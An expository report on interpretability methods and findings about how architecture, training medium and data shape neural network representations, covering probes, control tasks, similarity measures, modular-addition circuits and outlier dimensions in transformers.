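# How architecture, training medium and training data shape the internal representations of neural networks

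## What bias in a representation means and how it is measured

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer and applies a simple function to the result. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The list of numbers that a layer produces for an input is that layer's representation of the input.

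These patterns emerge from training, and researchers study them to find out what a network has learned, for instance whether a language model represents grammar. "Bias in a representation" means a systematic distortion in the patterns, which can mislead such studies. Social prejudice is only one example. The term is distinct from *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. On a standard argument, no learner can do without inductive bias.

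### A small network with two features

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that illustrates the problem. The network takes a list of binary values and gives two yes-or-no answers, one for an easy feature and one for a hard feature. A feature is any property of the input that a representation may encode. The easy feature is linear, meaning that a single weighted sum of the input values determines it. The hard feature is highly nonlinear. The simplest nonlinear case is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two values is on, and no single weighted sum can compute it. After training, the network gave both answers perfectly on lists that were not in its training data.

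The researchers then looked at the last layer before the output. Although the final step reads both answers off this layer in the same way, the easy feature explained over half of the variance in the layer's activity across inputs, while the hard feature explained around 5%. Anyone who looked only at the strongest patterns in the layer would find the easy feature and miss the hard one, even though the network computes both without error.

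Both features count as represented under the working criterion of Lampinen and colleagues, which is that one can reliably decode the feature from the activity and that changing the activity changes the output in the expected way. Philosophers of science often require more. Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that a scientific representation must let people draw justified conclusions about the thing it represents, and that evidence that a network uses some information does not yet give people a model of the world they can reason with. Experiments on bias mostly test the weaker criterion.

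### Where a distortion can come from

The *substrate* is what implements the learner, as opposed to what it learns from. It includes the architecture, the optimiser that adjusts the weights, the normalisation steps that rescale activity between layers, and the number format in which the hardware stores the results. Some authors use the word only for the levels below the architecture, such as number format and memory layout, but this report uses the wider sense. A substrate can also help the learner. Kieval argues that an architecture chosen on theoretical grounds builds in background knowledge, and so gives some reason, though a defeasible one, to think that the trained network tracks real structure.

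The *training medium* is the form in which a model receives information about the world. For a shepherd, 380 can be a quantity of sheep, but a language model receives it as a string of digits. As strings, 380 and 980 are similar because they differ in only one digit.

*Training-data bias* comes from what the examples contain, omit or repeat, whatever their form. The distinction between these sources is not always clear. For example, a tokeniser, which splits text into the chunks a language model receives, is engineered, like the architecture, but it belongs with the medium because it determines the form of the model's input.

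### Distorted compared with what?

Calling a representation distorted means comparing it with a reference standard. At least three standards are possible: the state of the world, the statistics of the training data, and the feature's role in the network's task.

Suppose an image classifier is trained on photographs that hobbyists took at their garden feeders, and that most of the photographs of robins were taken in snow. In the trained network, the representation of robins overlaps heavily with that of snow. This overlap accurately reflects the training data but distorts the world, where robins are also around in summer. Judged by task performance, it is useful for sorting next winter's photographs from the same hobbyists but harmful for counting robins in July.

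The task requires both answers equally, so one might expect the small network above to represent them with equal variance, but it does not. Lampinen and colleagues hesitate to call this "bias", because the unequal variance follows from real differences between the two features and has real consequences, such as how much the activity must be changed before the output changes. One could argue that the representation is exactly as it should be. They reply that analysts' inferences still go wrong, because many common methods treat variance as a proxy for importance. At least part of the bias is therefore in the measurement, which is a good reason to examine the methods closely.

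### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a feature from a representation while the network's own weights stay frozen. The usual version is linear. If h is the vector of activity that a word produces, the probe computes

softmax(Ah + b)

where A is a matrix and b a vector of trainable weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores into a probability for each possible label. If the probe then labels new examples correctly, the feature is *decodable*: the activity contains it in a form that weighted sums can extract.

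A probe is itself trained, so its accuracy may partly reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the representation encodes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this in part-of-speech tagging by assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and relabelling every occurrence of the word in the corpus with that tag. A representation of English should not encode these random tags, so a probe can predict them accurately only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

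A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe's 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe does nearly as well on random tags.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks are unlike language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal way to solve the task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe whose accuracy on the control task was only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task, which made it the least selective of the probes compared, though another baseline in the same paper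 suggested the opposite. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, prefer to count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. This count increases with the probe's complexity as well as its errors.

Even so, researchers continue to use selectivity, and the better recent studies design the random labels to control for whatever shortcut the probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of their main probes still beat their controls.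 On Llama 3.1 8B, the average margin was 0.284 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### The untrained network as a baseline

A second check runs the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Because this copy has learned nothing, anything the probe finds in it comes from the architecture and the way the input is encoded. Comparing the two networks therefore helps separate those effects from the effects of training.

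Probes can be accurate even on untrained layers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, found that the random layers of an untrained digit classifier cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a probe on an untrained layer above ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3% accuracy on parts of speech, against 96.6% for one on ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity was lower on the untrained layer (20.6 against 31.4), which suggests that the probe there relied more on recognising individual words.

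*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study in which uncorrected statistics appeared to show a dead salmon responding to human emotion, turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. The experimenters probed each layer of the language model BERT for whether a film review was positive, then repeated the procedure on 100 random reinitialisations. Every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. When they probed for parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The test measures only what the trained layers add beyond random ones. A layer can fail it and still contain the information, because much of that information is already in the word vectors and survives passing through random layers.

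What a comparison with a randomised network measures depends on which weights are randomised. In one experiment, researchers kept the learned word vectors of a small model, Pythia-160m, and randomised only the layers above them. A probe could explain about 45% of the variance in the coordinates of place names from the word vectors alone, but only 38% after the random layers. With the trained layers, the probe ended up explaining clearly more than with the random ones.

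A weak result on this test can also be the fault of the probe. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compared a trained network that designs molecules with an untrained twin on 32,054 molecules. For drug-likeness, the probe scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one. Yet only the trained network can generate good, synthesizable molecules, so training had clearly changed something that these probes did not detect. Other methods show a wide gap between trained and untrained networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which searched for features in single dimensions of language models, found that none of 175 candidates passed in untrained versions of Qwen and Gemma, though 11 passed in an untrained Mistral.

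### Interventions, and why decodable information may go unused

A probe shows that a representation contains information, but not whether the network uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, so accuracy doesn't show which of these directions, if any, the model relies on. An *intervention* tests this by changing a representation while the network runs and observing whether the output changes.

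In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information about a property from BERT's representations and measured how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none could beat always guessing the most common label. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, against 59.3% for the most common label, but deleting this information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy only from 94.1% to 94%. Deleting fine-grained part of speech lowered it to 12.3%, whereas removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 56.5%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in word-prediction accuracy.

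A network can carry information it doesn't use. The information may arrive with the input or alongside something useful, and training may put little pressure on the network to remove it. The network may also have already used it in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest BERT does with phrase boundaries.

However, deletion can overstate or understate how much a model relies on a property. For grammatical relations between words, the procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's layer, and accuracy fell to 7.1%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy to 12.3%, so most of the damage came from how many directions were removed, not which ones. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) reports an attempt to delete the label that a model had to predict, which hardly changed the model's performance, and suggests that the procedure may have missed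 redundant copies of the label. *The Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is "A or B". Deleting either node alone doesn't change the output, although both carry the signal.

A low probe score also doesn't prove that a model doesn't use a feature. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Replacing the activity at certain positions in the middle layers with activity from another image changed the predicted count, even though probes recovered little about the count there. At the final layer, probes recovered the count well from the same positions, but replacing the activity had no effect on the prediction.

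### Measures of similarity between networks

To answer many questions about bias, researchers must determine whether two networks represent the same inputs similarly. They cannot simply compare the networks unit by unit, because a given unit in one has no natural counterpart in the other. Similarity measures avoid this problem by comparing how each network represents the inputs in relation to one another.

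*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares two networks using the same set of inputs. For each network, it computes how dissimilar the activity patterns are for every pair of inputs, often as one minus their correlation. This gives a table with a row and a column for every input. The score is the correlation between the two networks' tables.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), the subject of Kornblith and colleagues (2019), *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, works on similarities instead. Let the rows of X and Y be the two networks' vectors for the same n inputs. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then hold the dot product of every pair of inputs. After centring, which removes the row and column averages, the score is

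CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and each norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or scaling all of it by one factor doesn't change the score, but stretching some directions more than others does.

*Mutual nearest neighbours* compares only local structure. For each input, it lists the k nearest inputs in each network and takes the share that the two lists have in common. If k is 10 and the lists share seven entries on average, the score is 0.7. Some measures are hybrids, such as the version of CKA in *RL's Razor* (2025), which counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both networks. Whether a score is high enough to be meaningful depends on what chance alone would produce.

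The problem in the small network also affects these measures. When Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks trained on both features with networks trained on one, the two-feature networks looked very similar to those that computed only the easy feature and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard task did not look especially similar to each other, partly because a network can compute something like exclusive-or in several ways, each of which discards different information. So a high score may mean only that two networks share their easy features, and two networks that compute the same thing can still get a low score.

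### Sparse autoencoders

Probes require the researcher to name a feature in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to find features without being told what to look for. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each activity vector as a sum of a few of them,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where fᵢ is the strength of entry i. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so for any one input nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers then try to name an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it.

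Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a dictionary of 16,384 entries for one layer of Gemma-2-9B to analyze a probe for true and false statements. Only about 12% of the entries most aligned with the probe were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Deleting these shared entries flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for equally large sets aligned only with the probe and 1% for random sets. The contrast shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% when the entries were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other. The result covers one model and one probe, so it is best treated as an illustration. Dictionary entries also need the same checks as probes. *The Dead Salmons* cites work in which sparse autoencoders found interpretable-looking features in transformers with random weights.

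### Isolating a cause

None of these instruments can identify the source of a distortion on its own. To find the source, researchers have to change one possible source while holding the others fixed, and compare the same measurement with and without the change.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) show in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a probe can recover a property that was no help in the network's training task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only the pairs in a standard dataset whose main verbs were both in the past tense (about 70,000 for training), so that tense could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on the ordinary dataset, cut to the same size. A probe recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy from the network trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% from the other, where chance is 50%. The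 tense information therefore did not come from variation in tense in the task's data.

The networks had all started from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the researchers started from random vectors instead and trained on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy at detecting tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, so most of the information about tense had come from the earlier training data. Representing tense is accurate to the world, since English sentences do differ in tense, but unnecessary for the task.

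Lampinen and colleagues applied the same logic to their easy and hard features. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance but did not close it, so the order of learning is only one of several causes. The gap generally persisted under different optimisers and forms of regularisation, and similar gaps appeared in transformers and convolutional networks. This suggests that no single choice of substrate is responsible.

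Such comparisons take little compute with small networks, so researchers can repeat each condition from several random starting points to see how much the representations vary with the starting point alone. With large language models, each condition requires another training run. Researchers who can't afford that compare models that companies have already released, which tend to differ in architecture, data and tokeniser at once. These comparisons can show that two representations differ without identifying the cause.

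## Small networks that compute the same function with different representations

Small networks take little compute to retrain. They are also useful for studying bias because researchers can choose the function a network must learn, so they know the right answer for every input and can check the network's output against it. If a network has learned two features equally well but one still dominates the representation, the imbalance can't be due to a failure to learn the other. Likewise, if two networks solve the same task perfectly but represent it differently, something other than the task must cause the difference.

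### Variance explained by a feature

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained the network whose easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, while its hard feature explained around 5%. The network has four layers and reads 32 binary values. The easy feature is the value of a single input. The hard feature is

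(W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

where W, X, Y and Z are four other inputs and "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2. The feature is therefore 1 when an odd number of the four inputs are on. The remaining 27 inputs are noise. The two features are statistically independent, and each has its own output.

A probe predicts a feature from the activity. To measure variance explained, the researchers run a regression in the opposite direction and predict the activity from the feature. Let f(I) be the feature's value for an input I, and let φ(I) be the layer's activity with its average over all inputs subtracted. The regression finds the weights B that best predict φ(I) from f(I), and the variance explained is

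R² = 1 − (average of ‖φ(I) − B f(I)‖²) / (average of ‖φ(I)‖²)

The researchers fit the regression on one set of inputs and score it on another.

A feature can explain a small share of the variance and still be perfectly readable. For example, a layer might have two units. The first is 3 when the easy feature is on and −3 when it is off, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the hard feature. If each feature is on half the time, the variance is 9 in the first unit and 1 in the second. The easy feature then explains 90% of the total variance and the hard feature 10%, but a linear probe could read either one without error.

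In the trained network, both features also affect the output. For each feature, the researchers used the regression to predict the network's activity with the feature present and with it absent, and took the difference. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference while the network ran. This flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test input and left its answers about the other feature unchanged, except when the change along the hard feature's direction was extremely large. A smaller change was enough to flip the answer about the hard feature, as its smaller variance would suggest.

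### Why the easy feature dominates

The network learned the easy feature almost at once, unsurprisingly, since a linear probe could decode it with at least 98% accuracy from the same layer of an untrained network. But the easy feature kept explaining more variance long after the network had mastered it. This increase was especially strong while the network was improving fastest on the hard feature, so learning the hard feature seems to have made the easy one more dominant.

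One possible cause of the gap is that the network learns the easy feature first. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap narrowed but did not close when the researchers added the easy feature only after the network had learned the hard one.

Another possible cause is that a network can represent a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. To compute exclusive-or, for example, it can check that at least one of two inputs is on and that they are not both on, or it can detect "X without Y" and "Y without X" separately. These methods produce different activity in the intermediate units. A network might also compute whether an odd number of inputs are on by first counting them. Its activity would then differ between counts of one and three, even though the answer is the same, and a regression from the answer alone would miss that difference.

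The researchers therefore replaced the hard feature's single value with a separate label for every pattern of the inputs relevant to it. Four binary inputs have 16 patterns, and any function of those inputs, however nonlinear, is a weighted sum of the 16 labels. The new regression can thus account for all activity that depends only on those inputs. When networks learned both features together, a large gap between the features still remained. When they learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature accounted for slightly more activity than the other.

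The two causes together explain the imbalance in these networks. To correct for it, the researchers had to retrain the network and know in advance which inputs were relevant to each feature, which would be much harder to do for a large language model.

### Frequency, output position and architecture

Equally difficult features can also explain unequal shares of the variance. In another experiment, a network learned two easy features and two hard ones. One feature of each type was present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The rare features explained less variance, although the network identified all four perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features effectively receive more updates during training, so the network learns them earlier.

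However, part of this gap would arise even without any effect of training. A binary feature that shifts the activity by a fixed amount contributes variance in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is how often the feature is present. This is 0.25 for a feature present half the time and 0.09 for one present 10% of the time, so the rarer feature would explain only 36% as much variance even if it shifted the activity just as far.

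The order in which a network gives its answers also affects its representations. The researchers tested this with a transformer, a network that processes sequences. Its encoder reads the whole input, and its decoder writes the answers one after another. They trained it on 128 datasets to output eight facts about a string of letters, in a different random order for each dataset. Features that came earlier in the answer generally explained more of the variance in the decoder's last layer before the output. Position had little effect in the encoder's final layer.

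Architecture can change which feature explains the most variance in a network's representations. The researchers trained image networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape, then examined the stage where the network pools information from across the image. Colour explained the most variance in networks without *residual connections*, shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. Shape explained the most in networks with them, even though colour was the easiest feature for both types to learn and shape the hardest. This effect depended on the task. When the images contained three objects and the networks also had to compare two of them, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in both types.

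Among the simple networks with binary inputs, deeper ones had larger gaps between easy and hard features, while width made little difference. The choice of optimiser mattered in combination with *dropout*, which switches off random units during training. With moderate dropout and the common optimiser Adam, the gap slightly favoured the hard feature, but only once training had fully converged.

### How the imbalance misleads common analyses

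*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the directions, called components, along which activity varies most. Researchers often keep only the top few components to plot or simplify a representation. In the network with one easy and one hard feature, a plot of the top two components shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature has no clear effect on the plot. When the researchers kept only these two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. Training on more easy features pushed the hard feature into lower-ranked components.

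Sparse autoencoders may have a similar weakness, because missing a high-variance feature adds more to their squared reconstruction error than missing a low-variance one.

High-variance features also dominate the distances that RSA relies on. In the imaginary two-unit layer, changing the easy feature moves the activity by 6, while changing the hard feature moves it by 2. Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks trained on different pairs of features, with five networks for each pair. Networks that had learned the same hard sums could appear less similar to one another than to networks that had learned only easy features. The results were similar when the researchers replaced Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the patterns.

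This affects comparisons between models and brains. Neuroscientists often use the similarity between different people's brain activity as an upper limit on how well a model could match it. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues show that this limit can be misleading. In their experiments, a network trained on easy tasks matched networks trained on hard tasks better than those networks matched one another. By that standard, it would be an excellent model of them even though it can't do the hard tasks.

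### Whether unequal variance is a bias

The unequal variance could reflect a real difference between the features, since computing whether an odd number of inputs are on takes several steps, while copying one input takes none. Lampinen and colleagues nevertheless treat the features' computational roles as equal, because each feature, once computed, contributes to exactly one output. They accept that "computational role" could reasonably include the difficulty of computing the feature, but they think this would change their terminology more than their conclusions.

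The experiment on learning order is a better answer to the objection. Two networks with the same architecture can learn the same two features, behave alike, and still divide the variance differently because one learned the hard feature first. Each feature is as difficult for one network as for the other, so difficulty alone cannot determine how much of the variance each feature should take up. A defender of the objection could say that the two networks compute the hard feature through different steps. The variance would then be evidence about those steps rather than about the feature's importance.

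The imbalance can also affect later behaviour. The researchers trained new classifiers on the network's representations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

Lampinen and colleagues use *homomorphic encryption*, a way of calculating with data while it stays encrypted, to show how far a representation can diverge from the computation it supports. A toy version that handles only addition encodes a number m as the remainder when 2ᵐ is divided by 101. The codes for 3 and 5 are 8 and 32. Multiplying these gives 256, which leaves a remainder of 54, and 54 is the code for 8, the correct sum. But the codes for 8, 9 and 10 are 54, 7 and 14, so nearby numbers do not have similar codes. Real schemes can carry out any calculation made of additions and multiplications, on codes designed to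 be unreadable without the key.

A system can therefore, in principle, compute with information that no simple probe would find in its activity, but this is weak evidence about what trained networks do. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that such practical constraints may push both brains and artificial networks towards simpler formats.

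### Two ways to add modulo 59

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that add two numbers modulo 59, which means finding the remainder after dividing a + b by 59. It compares transformers with two kinds of *attention*, the step in which each position in a sequence gathers information from the others. With ordinary attention, the network computes each position's weight from the input, while with uniform attention every position gets the same weight.

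Both kinds of network begin by looking up a learned vector for each number. In the two examples that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely, these vectors place the numbers on circles:

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. When k is 1, the numbers from 0 to 58 go round the circle in order, 6.1° apart. When k is 17, each number is 17 places further round than the one before. The network then gives every candidate answer c a score, and its answer is the candidate with the highest score. For a single circle, the scores in the two algorithms are:

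Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both are highest when c is the correct answer. The networks with ordinary attention used the Clock, and those with uniform attention used the Pizza. Nanda and colleagues had already found the Clock in a similar transformer.

Take 20 + 45 on the circle with k = 1. The sum is 65, which is 6 modulo 59. The number 20 lies at 122.0° and 45 at 274.6°. The Clock adds these angles to get 396.6°, the same direction as 36.6°, which is where 6 lies. The network has only the coordinates of the two points, (−0.530, 0.848) and (0.080, −0.997), so it has to add the angles by means of the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y:

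(−0.530)(0.080) − (0.848)(−0.997) = 0.803

This is the cosine of 36.6°, and a matching identity gives the sine. The calculation requires multiplying a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Ordinary attention can do this because it multiplies the information it passes along by weights that depend on the input.

The Pizza averages the two points instead. Their midpoint, (−0.2253, −0.0745), lies 0.237 from the centre in the direction 198.3°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on a single line through the centre. For the answer 6, this line points to 18.3° (half of 36.6°) at one end and 198.3° at the other. The lines for the 59 answers divide the disc into thin slices, like a pizza, and the network has to determine which slice the midpoint is in.

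It can do so with absolute values, which the standard layers of a network compute easily. Zhong and colleagues give a simple version. If the midpoint is (x, y), calculate

α = |x| − |y|

β = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

For 20 + 45, α is 0.151 and β is 0.105, so the point (α, β) lies at about 35°, where the closest number on the circle is 6. The method works because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so the calculation roughly doubles the midpoint's angle. The trained networks use a more complicated combination of the same kind.

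The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices are hard to distinguish. Three sums with the same answer show the effect on the circle with k = 1:

| Sum | Clock score for 6 | Pizza score for 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 + 33 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 20 + 45 | 1 | 0.237 |
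| 18 + 47 | 1 | 0.027 |

Networks compensate by combining several circles. On a circle with k = 17, for instance, 18 and 47 are no longer almost opposite, and the Pizza score for 6 rises to 0.44. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their uniform-attention network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

### How attention changes the solution

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify networks automatically. *Gradient symmetricity* is high when the same small change to either number's vector has the same effect on the scores. It should be close to 100% for the Pizza, since averaging treats both numbers alike. *Distance irrelevance* is high when the score for the correct answer does not depend on the difference a − b, and it should be low for the Pizza. The example with uniform attention had a gradient symmetricity of 99.37% and a distance irrelevance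 of 0.17. The example with ordinary attention had 33.36% and 0.85.

The researchers then blended the two kinds of attention in different proportions. Among the networks that arranged numbers in circles, those with a low share of ordinary attention learned the Pizza and those with a high share learned the Clock, with a clear transition between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to switch to the Clock. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the other layers, which benefit more from extra width than attention does. All the networks in this comparison reached 100% accuracy on validation data, so their answers alone would not have revealed which method they used.

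The contrast between the Clock and the Pizza describes a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34.31% of their one-layer transformers met their strict criterion for a circular arrangement, compared with about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

### The case for a single algorithm

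In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of one abstract algorithm. They derive it from the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits modular arithmetic into smaller problems. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 meets both conditions.

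Since 59 is prime, the theorem cannot be used to split a sum modulo 59. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with approximate groups of numbers. On the circle with k = 17, adding 7 to a number moves it only one place, because 7 × 17 is 119, or 1 modulo 59. The four nearest neighbours of 6 on this circle are therefore 13, 20, 58 and 51. On the circle with k = 3, they are 26, 46, 45 and 25. A unit tuned to either circle responds similarly to 6 and its neighbours there, but only 6 belongs to both groups. Real units respond to wider ranges, and the network adds up their contributions to find the best candidate.

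Several findings support this account. Most units in the first layer after the number vectors receive an input close to the sum of one wave that depends on a and another that depends on b. This is true in transformers with either kind of attention and in plain networks with no attention. The number of frequencies that networks learn grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, which matches the researchers' calculation of how many a network needs to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. When the modulus was 66, which has smaller factors, networks of every architecture tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact groups.

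An abstract algorithm can be implemented in different ways. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a method for searching a network of connections, which one programmer might write with a linked list and another with a queue. They allow that very different Clock and Pizza circuits could compute the features the algorithm needs. Their argument is therefore compatible with most of what Zhong and colleagues reported, but describes the networks in less detail.

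In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a later paper by an overlapping group, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock does not arise naturally in these networks and that transformers with either kind of attention form the Pizza's disc. They took the first layer after attention, grouped its units by frequency, and studied each group's activity just before the layer's nonlinear step. When every unit is a sum of two waves, the activity for all pairs of numbers must form a disc if the two waves are aligned in the same way. If the alignments are independent, it forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut, on which each number in a pair has its own circle.

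They tested this on two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one labelled Clock and one labelled Pizza. In both, the activity formed a disc, and two principal components explained over 99% of its variance. They also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most. The distributions of these pairs differed by only 0.0237 between networks with ordinary and uniform attention, on a measure where 0 means identical distributions.

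This is strong evidence that the two architectures have similar activity at that stage, but weaker evidence that they use the same algorithm throughout. The remaining 1% of the variance could matter, since the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network affected the output despite its small share. The examples in *The Clock and the Pizza* also differed in their gradients and in how their scores depended on a − b. These measurements cover the whole path from the number vectors to the output, and two networks could form the same disc and then process it differently.

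### The architectural differences that remain

The number of frequencies depends on how the network receives its input and on its depth. A plain network with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number, instead of learned number vectors, uses every available frequency, which is 29 for a modulus of 59. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either learned vectors or another layer greatly reduces the number of frequencies, but they do not know why.

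How a network combines the two numbers also has a large effect on its representation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained plain networks with the same number of units per layer and training settings. Some added the two number vectors before the first layer, and others joined them end to end. The networks that added the vectors formed a disc, as the transformers did. Those that joined them formed a torus, with four principal components that each explained about 25% of the variance. Units in the torus networks also responded about equally strongly to every pair, whereas units in the disc networks responded more weakly as the two numbers moved apart.

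Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc and the torus as members of one family because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc. But the projection discards information. On an ideal disc, 20 + 45 and 45 + 20 occupy the same point, so a probe could not determine whether the first number was 20 or 45. On the torus, a probe could recover it exactly.

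## Outlier dimensions and artefact tokens in transformers

In the modular-addition networks, changing the architecture changed the shape of a representation. In large transformers, the networks behind current language models, the substrate has a different effect: it makes a few numbers in the representations hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. The very largest barely change from one input to another. These values carry little information about the input, but they can dominate any measurement that is sensitive to size.

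### Why the residual stream should have no preferred axes

A transformer keeps a vector for each *token*, which in a language model is a word or a piece of a word. Each block of the network computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. The running total is called the *residual stream*. Attention blocks move information between tokens, while feed-forward blocks process each token separately.

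Blocks read from the stream and write to it through matrices of learned weights. Suppose someone rotates every vector x in the stream, so that it becomes Rx, where R is a rotation matrix. They can cancel the effect by replacing each reading matrix W with WRᵀ, because

WRᵀRx = Wx

and by replacing each writing matrix V with RV. The network still computes the same function, but every coordinate of the stream now holds a mixture of the old ones. Since the function doesn't favour one set of axes over another, one would expect each feature to lie in some arbitrary direction, spread thinly over all the coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature of length 100 would typically add about 100/√1280, or 2.8, to each.

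Tim Dettmers reported that real transformers have some coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than those in any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) reproduced the effect in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model with 200 million parameters. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280.

They also measured *kurtosis*, which is high when a few values in a set are extreme. It is the average fourth power of the values' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the variance. If features lay in random directions, a vector's coordinates would resemble draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same vectors. The extreme values therefore line up with the particular axes along which the computer stores the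 vectors.

### Normalisation, number format and the optimiser

Some part of the network or its training must therefore depend on the choice of axes. One candidate is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before it enters a block. The standard version subtracts the average of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, and both steps depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model without either step, and it performed just as well. Its values were, if anything, more extreme.

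Limited numerical precision is another possible explanation for outlier dimensions. Adding a small number to a large one on a computer loses digits, so it might help to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating a trained model's residual stream, which mixes the coordinates, changed its error by less than the difference between two random initializations.

They then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. These models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their streams was close to 3. The extreme values reappeared in the coordinates that the blocks used internally when all the blocks shared one rotation, but almost disappeared when each block had its own. The outliers seem to grow only when many blocks work along the same axes.

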